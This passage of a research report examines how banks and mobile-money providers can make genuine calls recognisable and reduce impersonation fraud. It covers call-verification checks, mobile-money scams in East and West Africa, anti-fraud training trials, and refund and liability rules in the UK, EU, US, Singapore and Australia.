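The difference is easy to miss, though, and a scam agent can explain it away by saying the wording is standard. With the customer's permission, the bank's app could also check the phone's calls. If the bank's records show that the customer rang at 14:02, but the customer's phone received a call from another number at 14:01 and is still on it, the bank should stop and investigate. This check wouldn't depend on anyone reading the prompt correctly, but it wouldn't cover customers who use a landline.

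The app's status screen also needs to show who placed the call. If it says only that the bank is "on a call with you", a criminal who has rung the bank while posing as the customer might make a scam call look genuine. Showing "We rang you" or "You rang us" would distinguish the two cases. Android's verified financial calls already make this distinction, because the phone checks whether the bank placed the incoming call.

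#### Customers who saw the details and went ahead

Clear wording on an approval screen doesn't always stop a scam. After Miss H had moved her money to Monzo, the caller told her that approving a notification would prevent a direct debit from leaving her account. Her approval instead authorised a card payment of £4,900 to a money-transfer company. Monzo pointed out that the approval screens showed the merchant and the amount. The Financial Ombudsman Service accepted that they named the merchant, but could understand why she still followed the instructions of someone she trusted.

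The merchant's name didn't contradict the caller's story, because a fraudulent direct debit would also have involved an unfamiliar company. A line saying that the approval would send money, and could not block a payment, would have contradicted it. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6124260*, on another disputed Zempler payment, describes screens that came closer, beginning with "Please confirm you'd like to make this purchase". The customer approved the payment anyway, so even a plain description of the action doesn't always stop a customer from approving it.

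Two cases from New Zealand show how much the wording of code messages matters, and its limits. In one, reported by RNZ (2025), the country's public broadcaster, the messages didn't warn the customer against sharing the codes, and the scammer's explanation was close to the codes' real purpose. In the second, the bank's terms told customers not to give codes even to its staff. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Customer justified in disclosing code to what she believed was bank employee* (2024) notes that banks do ask for codes in some situations, and says it is unreasonable to expect customers to recognise which requests are legitimate. Also, a customer on a call has the code message in front of them, rather than the terms and conditions.

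In the third case, by contrast, the bank was not liable. Its messages said to type the codes only into the app on the new device, not into any website. The customer received the texts but didn't act on them, according to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Clear scam warnings meant bank not liable for fraud loss*. The ombudsman thought she had most likely given her details away through a phishing link. Since the messages contained the right information, the problem seems to have been that she didn't pay attention to them.

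A bank can rely less on customers' attention by making approvals harder to misuse. Otsuka and colleagues describe a method for software agents in which each request carries a fresh signature over its details and the time, so a criminal who steals the signed request can't use it for something else. A bank's app could sign each approval this way. A signature approving a payment would then be valid only for that payment and recipient, and a tap that confirmed a phone call couldn't authorise a transfer.

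Binding a code to one action doesn't help when the criminal has chosen that action from the start. In the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman's *CS25 Unauthorised payaments following OPT scam*, a couple disclosed a code on a call, and the fraudster used it to register a new device and take £4,750. Binding the code to device registration would not have stopped the fraud. A better control would require the old and new phones to detect each other over Bluetooth, which a distant caller couldn't arrange. Passkeys already use such a check when one device signs in with a passkey stored on another. Customers who had lost the old phone would need a slower route, such as a branch visit.

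### When calling back fails

Calling back avoids most of these problems because the customer chooses whom to talk to. It fails if the customer has the wrong number, or if the phone no longer connects calls to the number dialed.

The simplest failure is calling the wrong number. In June 2023, an Australian HSBC customer known as Mr T received a text about a $740 Amazon payment with a number to call. According to Information Age's *Scam victim scores landmark win over banking giant*, he heard an automated menu identical to the bank's. He gave out two six-digit passcodes, and a transaction of $47,178.54 appeared on his account. The menu was also copied, and he might have taken it as a sign that he had reached the bank.

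*Scam alert banking impersonation scams* (2025), from Australia's telecoms regulator, the ACMA, tells people never to use a number in a suspicious message and to contact the bank through its app or website. Finding the website through a search engine brings back some risk, because criminals can buy adverts or set up pages that show false support numbers. The number on the bank card is safer, and a call button inside the app is safer still, because the customer doesn't have to find or copy anything.

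A customer who has unknowingly switched on call forwarding to a scammer's number can still ring the bank, but the bank's calls to the customer go to the scammer. An agent that rings about a suspicious £240 payment would then ask the scammer whether the payment was genuine, and the scammer would say yes. This is a strong reason never to release a payment based on a spoken answer to an outbound call.

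Pogorelec reports that Android's warning about call-forwarding codes was due from early December 2026. The warning still relies on the customer to stop while on a call with someone who has just explained why the code is necessary. Banks could add a check that doesn't depend on the customer by asking the customer's carrier whether call forwarding is on before an agent makes a fraud-alert call.

Malicious phone apps are the most serious threat to calling back, because they can interfere with the customer's own calls. When a customer calls the bank, FakeCall, a family of Android malware that has targeted bank customers in South Korea, can redirect the call to criminals while the screen shows the bank's real number. Ashraf predicts that criminals will intercept more of these verification calls as calling back becomes common, sometimes answering with cloned voices, but has not yet tested the prediction.

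Such an app first has to get onto the phone. Google says Android already stops people from turning off Play Protect, its built-in security scanner, during a call with someone who isn't in their contacts. A December 2026 update also stops them from switching on Developer options during such calls, according to *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026). Developer options is a menu for programmers that can let a connected computer control the phone.

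These blocks apply only during the call, so a scammer can tell the customer to hang up and follow written instructions. Some criminals don't pose as a bank. In June 2026, CommBank described fake social media groups for free activities such as tai chi and hiking, whose organisers asked members to download an app designed to steal personal or banking information.

A customer who may have installed such an app should call the bank from someone else's phone, using the number on the card, because malware on the customer's own phone can't redirect that call.

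## What works for mobile-money customers with basic phones?

CallerCheck and the other app-based checks need a smartphone, and many mobile-money customers don't have one. Mobile money handled $1.68 trillion of transactions in 2024 across more than two billion accounts, according to figures from the mobile industry body GSMA cited in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026).

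### How the money moves and how callers steal it

A mobile-money customer's phone number is their account number. To pay money in, the customer hands cash to a local agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits the account. To send money, the customer dials a USSD code such as \*170#, picks an option from the text menu the network returns, and types the recipient's number, the amount and a PIN. The network recognises the SIM card, so the customer needs no username and can use almost any phone.

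To steal from an account, a thief needs either the customer's PIN and control of their phone number, or a way to get the customer to make the transfer. In a false reversal scam, for example, a caller claims to have sent the customer money by mistake and asks for it back, often after a fake text announcing the deposit. No deposit was made, so the customer sends the thief their own money.

The story is believable because people often send money to the wrong number. In a 2025 survey of Kenyan users, 80% of those who used payment services had done so at some point, and 68% of them never got the money back. Some callers who ask for their money back are honest, so providers can't promise that every such call is a scam. Customers can protect themselves by checking their balance in the USSD menu instead of trusting the text, and by leaving any reversal to the provider. *Tips for staying safe*, from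 Safaricom, the Kenyan telecom that runs M-Pesa, says its staff will never ring customers and send them to a local agent for a reversal.

Other callers pose as customer care and ask for the PIN. A thief who doesn't control the number can do little with a PIN, so some callers dictate menu choices for the customer to type. Safaricom tells customers not to key in instructions from unknown callers.

In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades the telecom to move the customer's number to a new SIM card. The customer's calls, texts and mobile-money account then go to the criminal's phone. A Kenyan interviewed for *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023) believed the telecom would change the PIN for anyone who had the right ID.

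### Who is exposed

In 2025, Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation, surveyed users of digital financial services in Kenya and Uganda. *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,000 people, and *FCPS Uganda 2025*, by the same team, 1,001. Interviewers stopped people in markets, half of them in the two largest cities and half in rural districts.

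| | Kenya | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Had a fraud attempt in the past year | 70% | 61% |
| Lost money to fraud in the past year | 14% | 9% |
| Median loss in the latest fraud | $19 | $22 |
| Use a smartphone as their main phone | 75% | Over half |
| Use a SIM in someone else's name | 10% | 36% |
| Formally reported the latest attempt | 32% | 22% |
| Struggled to reach customer care | 25% | Over 20% |

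The samples contain too many city dwellers to represent either country. In the World Bank's Findex survey, 66% of Kenyan users and 50% of Ugandan users owned a smartphone, so basic phones are more common than the table suggests.

Smartphone owners don't necessarily use the provider's app, either. Most of the Kenyans with smartphones preferred USSD menus. Among these smartphone owners, 37% of those who used mobile banking and 29% of those who didn't preferred apps. Only about a quarter of everyone interviewed preferred apps. Some of the others may have the app installed, but they would have to think of opening it during a suspicious call.

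Evidence from Uganda and Kenya doesn't clearly show that people with basic phones are the most exposed to fraud. In Uganda, city dwellers and better-educated people, who were more likely to have smartphones, reported more fraud attempts and were more likely to say they had lost money. In Kenya, rural and older people reported more attempts, but urban and middle-aged people were more likely to have lost money.

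Differences in reporting may explain some of this. *Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023) suggests that less educated Kenyans may fail to recognise some attempts or be less willing to report them. A better reason to worry about poorer customers is how much a small theft hurts them. The median Ugandan victim lost 23% of a typical household's monthly income, and half of the Ugandans interviewed would struggle to find $52 within a month in an emergency.

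Similar surveys in Rwanda and Tanzania also found that more than 60% of users had faced fraud attempts, according to CGAP's *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance*. CGAP is a research partnership on financial inclusion based at the World Bank.

Most victims of mobile-money fraud in Kenya seem never to appear in the official figures. Njaaga, in *Banks lose Sh1.9bn to fraud as mobile money scams rise*, puts the country's losses at 1.09 billion shillings, or about $8 million, over 11 months of 2026. Multiplying Blackmon and colleagues' average loss by the number of Kenyan users gives about $280 million a year. That estimate is crude, because the sample is unrepresentative and a few large losses can raise the average a lot, but it is more than thirty times the official figure.

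### Cases from four countries

allAfrica's *Mobile Money Features in Half of Reported Fraud Cases* (2026) reports that mobile money was the payment method or destination in 51 of the 102 computer-fraud cases that Kenya's cybercrime committee reviewed between February and July 2026. Safaricom says callers who pose as its staff often use a personal line and already know the customer's name.

The company has added several protections that work on a basic phone. Customers can dial \*100\*100# to stop anyone from swapping their SIM in their absence. They get a text from 707 if someone tries to register a new line with their ID, and they can report suspicious numbers by texting 333. The SIM lock is the most valuable because it still works after a caller has fooled the customer.

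New features can give scammers new ways to steal, though. *How Fraudsters Are Exploiting M-PESA's Shiriki Pay Feature* (Kamau, 2026) reports a Safaricom warning about callers who persuade customers to add them as "trusted beneficiaries" and then use that access to steal. Customers can add a caller this way without breaking the rule against sharing a PIN.

MTN, the telecom that runs Ghana's MoMo service, had more than 17 million mobile-money users in May 2025. More than 23,000 of them phoned customer care each month about suspicious calls, according to YEN's *MTN Official Shares Details Of Customers Who Fall Victim To Momo Fraud* (2025). That is about one user in 740, counting reports rather than thefts.

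In a case that spread on TikTok in early 2026, a customer shared security codes with a caller, who used them to register the customer's account on another device and make transactions. MTN's mobile-money company replied that it never asks for codes or PINs and that every security message warns customers not to share them, according to AmaGhanaOnline's *MobileMoney Ltd responds to viral TikTok video by healwithdiana* (2026). The company blocked the caller's number from MoMo and voice calls.

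*Development of a Fraud Alert System for Mobile Money Subscribers in Ghana* points out that a scammer whose number is blocked can register another SIM, so blocking numbers does little to stop scammers for long. App registration deserves more attention. If a PIN and a code are enough to open any account on a new device, people who have never owned a smartphone bear the app's risk without getting any of its protections. A provider could keep app access off until the customer turns it on from the USSD menu, much as Safaricom lets customers lock their SIMs.

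*A software security review on Uganda's Mobile Money Services* (2025) collects customers' posts about thefts that followed the loss of a SIM. One customer said that a thief withdrew 1.1 million shillings (about $300) within minutes of stealing the phone. Another said they replaced a stolen SIM within hours but still lost 800,000 shillings and found a loan of 100,000 in their name. Nobody has independently checked these complaints.

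In April 2024, Uganda's central bank ordered operators to check a government ID before any digital transaction of at least a million shillings (about $260). Critics objected that many Ugandans have no ID card, according to Biometric Update's *Criticisms as Uganda orders ID verification for digital financial transactions*. The threshold is also about twelve times the median fraud loss, so most thefts would fall below it.

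ID checks protect the person who registered the SIM, and in Uganda that is often not the person using it. People in Kenya and Tanzania who used SIMs registered in other people's names feared that they would never regain access if the SIM was blocked, and some avoided keeping money on it. A SIM lock that the registered owner can lift in person would not protect the user from that owner.

*We Even Borrowed Money From Our Neighbor* (Razaq et al., 2021) draws on interviews in Pakistan about call and text fraud with 96 people, including 71 victims, 15 mobile-money agents and three officials who investigate such cases. Interviews on this scale can show how victims fall for the calls, but not how common the fraud is or whether any provider's response reduced it. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn describes a bank customer, Haseeb, who blamed himself for being "stupid" after he gave a caller his PIN and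 lost 60,000 rupees within five minutes.

### One official number

Safaricom promises to call customers only from 0722 000 000, and MTN Ghana promises to use only 0244 300 000. The rule costs nothing and works on any phone that displays numbers. One advantage over an app confirmation is that a scammer's call from an ordinary line shows the wrong number on the customer's screen, which can warn them before they answer.

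There is some evidence that customers check the number a call comes from. Around 40% of the Kenyans in the IPA survey said they had recognised scams from signs such as an unfamiliar transaction or a call from a number that didn't belong to an institution. In Uganda, nearly half named signs that included calls from ordinary numbers. But people can only describe the scams they noticed. Many had also learned the signs from their own experience or from friends, so the campaigns may have contributed little.

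Complaints about calls from Safaricom's own number are evidence against the rule. In The Standard's *Safaricom probes insider fraud claims*, subscribers said that supposed customer-care staff had called from 0722 000 000 and recited their M-Pesa transactions. Techweez (2020) thought there were few victims but noted that they had large balances, so it suspected that someone inside the company was leaking information. The reports don't establish whether the callers spoofed the number or had access to Safaricom's systems. In Pakistan, two people told Dawn that scam calls had shown their bank's official number.

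In these cases, the promise to call only from the official number helped the criminals, because customers had learned to trust calls from it. As Techweez asked, "who wouldn't believe a call originating from the number?" A call from any other number isn't from the company, but a call from the official number might not be either. Providers could include that warning in the same sentence as the number.

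Mobile-money operators could also make their number much harder to fake. Banks depend on other companies to deliver their calls, and a digital signature such as STIR/SHAKEN's can be lost along the way. But a call to an M-Pesa customer normally ends on Safaricom's own network, so Safaricom can reject any call from outside that shows its number, 0722 000 000, without signatures or new handsets. This would stop spoofing, but not fraud by a dishonest employee.

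Modern Ghana's *MTN launches MoMo U4Know project* lists the four lessons of MTN's campaign in Ghana: keep your PIN secret, don't discuss your MoMo account on any call you receive, expect MTN to call only from 0244300000, and call 100 for help. The second lesson is stronger than the third because a customer who followed it would be safe even if a scammer faked the official number.

MTN's campaign tells customers to refuse calls about MoMo, but other MTN statements weaken that advice. Daily Guide's *MTN Urges Customers to Guard MoMo PINs Against Rising Fraud Cases* reports that the company uses the official number to contact customers about MoMo. Newscenta (2025) quotes a looser version, in which genuine calls come from numbers "starting with" 0244300000. That is already a complete ten-digit number, so the wording could lead customers to trust calls from other numbers. MTN would do better to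 stop calling customers about their accounts and tell them it has stopped.

### Checking a call without an app

Safaricom's "Check if Safaricom is calling" tool is in the company's smartphone app, so customers with basic phones can't use it. The customer types in a number and the app reports whether it is official, according to Android Kenya's *How to verify if Safaricom calling you* (2024). As described, the tool doesn't check whether Safaricom is making the call, so it would presumably approve a spoofed call from 0722 000 000, the one official number. It also doesn't help customers who already remember that number.

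#### A USSD call record

A USSD menu could do better with an option called "Has the company rung me?", which would show the time and reason of every recent call or, if there had been none, "We have not called you this week." The network already recognises the SIM, so the customer wouldn't have to log in. A record of past calls is also more useful than Monzo's live status, because opening a menu during a call can be awkward on a basic phone, and a record would let the customer hang up before checking.

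MTN Ghana's \*170# menu lets customers report a fraudulent number, according to MTN Ghana's *How do I report Mobile Money fraud?*, and in 2026 the company launched the short number 419 for fraud reports. Both work on basic phones, but neither is described as a way to check whether a call is genuine.

The option to check a call should be in the menu that customers already use to send money. A new code would be dangerous because the codes that turn on call forwarding look similar, and a scam agent could read one out and say that it checks the call. For the same reason, the company's real agent should never read out a code to dial.

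#### A message from the network

A text that announces a call in advance works on every phone, but criminals can send texts too. In Malawi, scammers pose as telecoms in Chichewa texts and threaten to close customers' accounts, according to *Using Machine Learning to Detect Fraudulent SMSs in Chichewa* (2025).

A personal code in a text could show customers that the message is real. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Nigeria with 780 people, mostly small-business owners. Each received or chose a five-digit code and was told it would prove later messages genuine. Three weeks later, the researchers texted them to ask for their month and year of birth, and randomly included the code in some of the messages. About 28% replied when the text contained the code and 25% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to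 chance.

The researchers warn against reading too much into this, since many people said they were busy or forgot. The 25% is more troubling than the small difference, because these people sent personal details in reply to a text that lacked the one sign they had been told to expect. The text was genuine and they may have recognised the project, so they might have been warier of a stranger. But the result resembles that of the bank customers who typed their passwords when their picture was missing.

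#### Ringing back or asking a local agent

A short number such as MTN's 100 is easy to remember for customers who would rather ring back, but a quarter of the Kenyans surveyed had struggled to reach customer care when they needed it. Of the Kenyans who sought help with a problem, 36% spent money on it, for example on airtime or travel. They spent $3.09 on average, a sixth of the median fraud loss, so a number for checking calls should be free.

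Customers can check a suspicious call with a local mobile-money agent, whom the scammer doesn't control. In an example from IPA, an agent realised that a call to a customer named Jane was a scam and stopped her from falling for it. Nearly all users visit agents, and the walk there gives them time to think.

However, agents are not always reliable advisers. Only 26% of the Ugandans interviewed fully trusted them, and fewer than half were sure that an agent could answer their questions. Scammers also pose as agents, according to interviews in *The Role of User-Agent Interactions on Mobile Money Practices* (2023). If a caller chooses the agent or stays on the line during the visit, the check offers no protection. A provider could give agents a number to call for confirmation. It could also tell customers to choose an agent they already know, hang up before going, and never say their PIN during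 the visit.

### Lessons over the phone

Bird and Mazer's trial of 27,162 mobile-money users in Uganda is the best evidence that teaching can reduce fraud losses among people with basic phones. The trained group could dial into a free audio game on the telecom Airtel's \*161 menu about a couple who run a small business. Scammers call the couple and ask for a PIN, pose as their mobile-money provider or offer a prize. The player presses keys to choose a response under time pressure, then hears what happens. The game teaches players to pause, check through a trusted channel, then refuse, hang up or report.

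Six to nine months later, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud. The researchers' nationwide projection implies about two fewer fraud cases a year per hundred people who finish the game. Users reported these losses themselves, and people who have taken a course on fraud may be reluctant to admit that they fell for a scam.

Training led people to file more fraud complaints with Uganda's regulator, which is evidence of a change in behavior that doesn't rely on their memory. The researchers put the increase at 67%, though the rise they report elsewhere, 0.36 percentage points from a base of 0.7%, is an increase of about 50%. Trained users also saved more through mobile money, so the lessons didn't frighten them away from it.

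In the same study, fraud-prevention texts sent to people who hadn't played the game had no significant effect on their ability to deal with fraud. That is discouraging for awareness campaigns. Khusoko (2022) reports that Safaricom sent 63 million texts in one campaign, about two for every Kenyan who uses digital finance.

#### Why other lessons failed

Kubilay and colleagues showed 1,000 Kenyans 12 real-life messages, eight of them scams. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half of the participants saw the tips that banks and telecoms usually give, such as to watch for spelling mistakes and unknown senders. This group then caught more scams but also rejected more genuine messages, so overall they were no better at telling them apart. Rejections seemed to rise most for genuine messages that shared features with scams. The tips improved judgement only among educated people and experienced users.

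Byrne and colleagues gave some of their Nigerian participants up to 25 minutes of training on the signs of fraud, then asked them to judge 20 invented scenarios. Their accuracy didn't improve, but those who had learned the signs became 3 to 5% more confident.

The Ugandan game takes about 20 minutes, so the length of the lesson doesn't explain its better result. It may have worked better because it let people practise and hear the consequences. It also taught people to always hang up and check, which doesn't require them to be good at spotting scams. The other lessons taught people to judge messages by their appearance.

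The results conflict less than they seem to, because the Nigerian experiment was too small to detect an improvement in accuracy of less than about 5%. It could easily have missed a benefit of two cases per hundred people. At least 90% of the people in each Nigerian group had access to a smartphone, and the Kenyan study took place online, so neither provides much evidence about customers with basic phones.

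Bird and Mazer estimate that offering the game to 11.4 million Ugandans would prevent $3.5 million to $4.5 million of losses a year. It would cost less than that, about $30,000 if telecoms carried it free and $789,000 at commercial rates. The estimate assumes that 72.7% of people finish the game, but the trial's plan offered users a reward for completing each level, and fewer might finish without one.

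*Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use* (Barasa et al., 2026), a related experiment under way in Kenya, is designed to measure how people respond to genuine and fraudulent texts. The study is online, so it will not show how people with basic phones respond to a live caller.

### Voice AI in local languages

None of these surveys or trials tested a voice AI agent, and there is no good evidence that mobile-money providers have deployed one in local languages. The Ugandan game used recorded audio. Viamo, which delivered the game, works in 29 countries and 66 languages. This shows that spoken services can reach people who can't read a menu, but it doesn't show that conversational software would serve them well.

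Some customers need an alternative to USSD menus. In Uganda, 18% of those interviewed had found USSD menus or apps difficult to use in the past year. A voice AI agent on a free inbound number could immediately tell customers, in their own language, whether the company had called them. Like the USSD menu, it could do this without asking security questions.

A recognised SIM doesn't prove who is holding the phone, because some people share phones and thieves steal them. So the agent should only take actions that can't lose the customer money, such as reporting a caller or freezing the account, and it should never take a PIN by voice. Before launch, the provider would have to test the never-ask rule separately in every language, because a filter that catches a forbidden question in English may miss it in Luganda.

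Outbound calls are a worse idea, because customers who got used to them might trust a scam agent that spoke their language.

Safaricom also encourages customers to register their voice as a password. This proves the customer's identity to the company but doesn't help the customer check that a caller is from Safaricom. It may give scammers a reason to keep people talking, because a recording could help them clone the customer's voice.

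### Delays that work on any phone

USSD menus run on the provider's computers, so a provider can delay a suspicious payment whatever phone the customer has. CGAP lists deliberate pauses before risky transfers among measures that have shown some success against fraud.

The amount that triggers the delay has to suit small accounts. India's proposed threshold of 10,000 rupees is about five times the median loss in Kenya and Uganda, so most thefts there would fall below it. A $20 threshold would cover roughly half of the thefts and probably a much larger share of the money, since the survey figures imply that the average victim in each country lost more than $60 over the year.

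A threshold that low would also delay school fees, hospital bills and money for relatives. A provider could limit the delay to the first payment to a new number and to new trusted beneficiaries, which would cover false reversals and the Shiriki Pay fraud. Repeat payments to family would still go through immediately. The provider could test whether the delay prevents more harm than it causes by introducing it for a random group of customers and comparing their fraud losses and complaints with everyone else's.

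## Do liability and disclosure rules make real callers easier to recognise?

Banks pay to make their phone agents recognisable, but customers would bear many of the losses if they didn't. If the law makes banks refund victims, preventing a theft also saves the bank money. Other laws regulate the call itself, forbidding callers to impersonate someone else or requiring automated callers to identify themselves.

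### One theft under five sets of rules

Suppose a scam agent calls a customer, displays the bank's real number and claims to be the bank's fraud assistant. The customer reads out a one-time code, and the criminals use it to take 1,000 (in pounds, euros or dollars) from the account. The agent then persuades the customer to send another 4,000 to a "safe account" at a different bank in the same country. The customer reports everything that evening. The bank promises on its website never to ask for a code or tell customers to move money.

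| Rules | The 1,000 taken with the code | The 4,000 the customer sent |
|---|---|---|
| UK, since October 2024 | The bank refunds at least 965, unless the customer was grossly negligent | The two banks share a refund of at least 3,900, with the same exception |
| EU, agreed text, not yet in force | The bank refunds at least 950, with the same exception | The bank refunds all 4,000, with the same exception |
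| US, Regulation E | The bank refunds at least 950 | The customer bears the loss |
| Singapore, Shared Responsibility Framework | Outside the framework | Outside the framework |
| Australia, Scams Prevention Framework, from March 2027 | An older code on electronic payments applies | A bank or telecom pays if it failed in its duties |

**United Kingdom.** British banks have long had to refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, less up to £35. Victims of authorised payment fraud often depended on a voluntary code, which led to complaints of a refund "lottery", according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund these victims too, up to £85,000, though a bank may hold back £100 of each claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so on a £4,000 loss each would pay about £2,000. The refund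 doesn't depend on who the caller claimed to be, so a customer fooled by a fake phone company would have the same right to it. The rules cover only payments within the UK.

**European Union.** Governments in the Council adopted the new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, 2026, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*). The new refund right then starts 21 months after the regulation enters into force, probably in the second half of 2028.

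The Council of the European Union's April 2026 compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, treats the two losses separately. The bank must normally refund the 1,000 by the end of the next business day, though the customer may bear up to €50. If the bank has objective reasons to suspect gross negligence, it has 15 business days to investigate.

The 4,000 comes under Article 59, which covers a fraudster who poses as the customer's own bank through "communication channels attributed to" that bank. The customer must report the fraud to the bank and the police without undue delay. The scam agent in the example displayed the bank's number, so the customer would get the full amount. If it had called from an unknown mobile number and used only the bank's name, the customer would probably get nothing. The recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles)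 list the bank's email address, phone number, website and app as examples of channels, and they include fake copies of the website or app. They don't mention copies of the bank's voice AI agent, so courts may have to decide whether imitating a well-known agent is enough.

This wording affects what banks gain from protecting their numbers. If carriers and phones block every call that spoofs a bank's number, some scammers will give up and others will ring from ordinary lines. The bank then has fewer thefts to refund, and it can refuse more of the remaining claims because the caller didn't use its channels. Fewer customers are robbed, but those who are still fooled are less likely to get a refund. Article 59 also doesn't cover scams in which an agent poses as a phone company, unless that company runs the customer's payment account.

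Until the regulation applies, European customers have a right to refunds mainly for payments they didn't authorise. In Ireland, customers bore about 75% of payment fraud losses in 2025 (€84 million of €112.7 million), according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). These figures cover every kind of payment fraud, not only impersonation.

**United States.** Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, protects customers against transfers that somebody else initiates without authority. Under the official commentary, this includes transfers by a thief who obtained the means of access through fraud, so the rule covers the 1,000 the thief took, even though the customer read out the code. A customer who reports the theft within two business days loses at most $50, but one who waits can lose much more. The rule doesn't cover the 4,000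 because the customer initiated that payment. Since 2023, the private rules of Zelle, a payment network owned by large US banks, have required its members to refund some victims of impersonation.

Regulation E gives US banks a strong financial reason to stop relying on codes, but no comparable reason to stop the "safe account" scam.

Singapore's framework took effect in December 2024 and deals with phishing, in which a victim enters login details on a fake website or app. The bank pays if it failed in any of its listed duties, such as sending payment alerts or delaying access from a new device. If the bank met all its duties but the telecom failed in its own, which concern text messages, the telecom pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss. The framework excludes secrets that a victim reads out on a call and payments that the victim authorises, so it covers neither loss in the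 example. If the scam agent had texted a link to a fake website instead of asking for the code aloud, the framework could have covered the 1,000. For the scam in the example, it gives neither firm a reason to make its calls recognisable.

**Australia.** Most duties on banks, telecoms and digital platforms begin on 31 March 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a page by the financial regulator ASIC. A single free service, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, will handle disputes with all three. Penalties will reach A$50 million per breach, and victims will be able to sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The government's May 2026 draft rules would also refund verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation. The customer in the example lost more than that, so the outcome would depend on whether a firm had failed to take reasonable steps.

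Australia already has an electronic payments code under which customers can lose their protection if they voluntarily disclose a passcode. When Mr T read two passcodes to a fake HSBC line, the complaints authority ordered the bank to refund him, reasoning that a person who has been deceived doesn't disclose a code voluntarily.

### Does a published never-ask rule count against the customer?

A never-ask rule could benefit banks even if it didn't prevent fraud. A bank that has told customers never to read out a code might argue that anyone who does so has been careless and should bear the loss.

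Regulation E rules this out. Its commentary bars banks from using a customer's negligence to increase the customer's share of an unauthorised loss, even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. The FCC warns the public that banks will never call or text to ask customers to move money to protect it, and has joined a national campaign called "Never, Ever" to spread such rules. A customer who ignored the campaign would still recover the 1,000 and lose the 4,000.

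In the UK, banks can refuse to refund an authorised payment if the customer was grossly negligent in failing to meet a "consumer standard of caution". Among other things, customers must take notice of specific, directed warnings about the payment from their bank or the authorities. A general promise on a website is neither specific nor directed, so ignoring it shouldn't be grounds for refusing a refund. Banks can't apply the standard to customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

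The EU text is less definite. Gross negligence means "a significant degree of carelessness", and the example in the recitals is keeping login details beside the card where others can easily find them. Courts and complaints bodies should consider how new and complex the fraud was, whether the customer had fallen for the same type of fraud before, and whether the bank gave "clear, specific and bespoke warnings". A published rule would be weak evidence against the customer, but a sentence in the passcode text saying that even the bank never asks for the code would be stronger.

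The EU text also requires the bank to prove gross negligence, and a record showing that the customer correctly approved the payment isn't necessarily enough. Before refusing a refund, the bank must invite the customer to explain what happened. It can't hold the lack of a recording of the scam call against the customer, since few people would have one.

The warnings that best protect customers also most help a bank refuse a refund. Suppose a customer about to pay into a "safe account" sees the message proposed earlier, "You are on a call, and it isn't with us." If the customer pays anyway, the bank can show that the customer ignored a specific warning. But in Schechter and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the people who used their own accounts went past a full-page warning, and a test of negligence that so many ordinary people would fail is too strict.

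A fairer test would also consider whether the bank's real agents ask for codes, as New Zealand's banking ombudsman has done. The EU's list of factors isn't exhaustive, and the recitals encourage the European Banking Authority, which coordinates national regulators, to issue guidance because countries interpret gross negligence differently. That guidance could bar a bank whose agents ask for codes on any call from treating a customer who reads one out as grossly negligent. Banks would then have a financial reason to make sure their agents never ask for codes.

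### What happened after the UK began refunding victims

The UK provides the best evidence on how refunds affect fraud, because its refund rules have been in force for more than two years. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which wrote the rules, reports that victims had received £316 million by the end of March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days.

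Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) examined whether the rules also reduced fraud. (APP stands for authorised push payment, the British term for a transfer the victim makes.) The consultancy compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to June 2025, using data from 20 banks and other payment firms and counting only confirmed scams that victims reported within six months of paying. Losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and from £181 to £116 per million pounds sent.

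The rules began for the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. UK Finance, the banking trade body, had recorded falling losses to authorised fraud since 2021, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Frontier Economics' main evidence that the rules were responsible is that the firms with the highest fraud rates in 2023 improved most. But firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year whatever the rules are. Interviews with firms provide some support, since one called the refund requirement "the main driver behind the investment".

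Some of the fraud also seems to have moved to international payments, which the rules don't cover. Losses on those rose by £39 million a year, more than half the size of the measured fall. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Frontier Economics puts the net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year without the international increase. With that increase and an allowance for scams that hadn't yet come to light, its estimate ranges from a net loss of £4 million to a net gain of £8 million. Neither range includes a value for the distress that victims avoided.

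Victims got back 65% of all confirmed losses, up from 54%. The 65% is lower than the regulator's 88% because it includes losses outside the rules. Victims' chances of a refund still depend on their bank. Some firms refunded nothing above the £85,000 limit, while others refunded nearly everything. Banks that had followed the old voluntary code held back part of the refund in 53% of cases, compared with 93% for other firms.

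These figures cover every kind of scam, including fake online shops, so they don't show how much losses to fake bank calls fell.

### Do refunds make customers careless?

The main objection to refunds is moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else bears the loss. The recitals of the EU text list "moral hazard and a reduction in the customer's vigilance" as reasons not to refund every fraud. Before the UK rules began, some people also feared that guaranteed refunds would attract criminals and so increase scams.

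The early figures didn't show such an increase. Victims made about 46,000 claims in the first three months, compared with an average of 56,000 in similar periods of 2023, according to Payment Expert (2025). The regulator warned that changes in definitions made the comparison difficult. Claims rose over the first 13 months and have been steady since.

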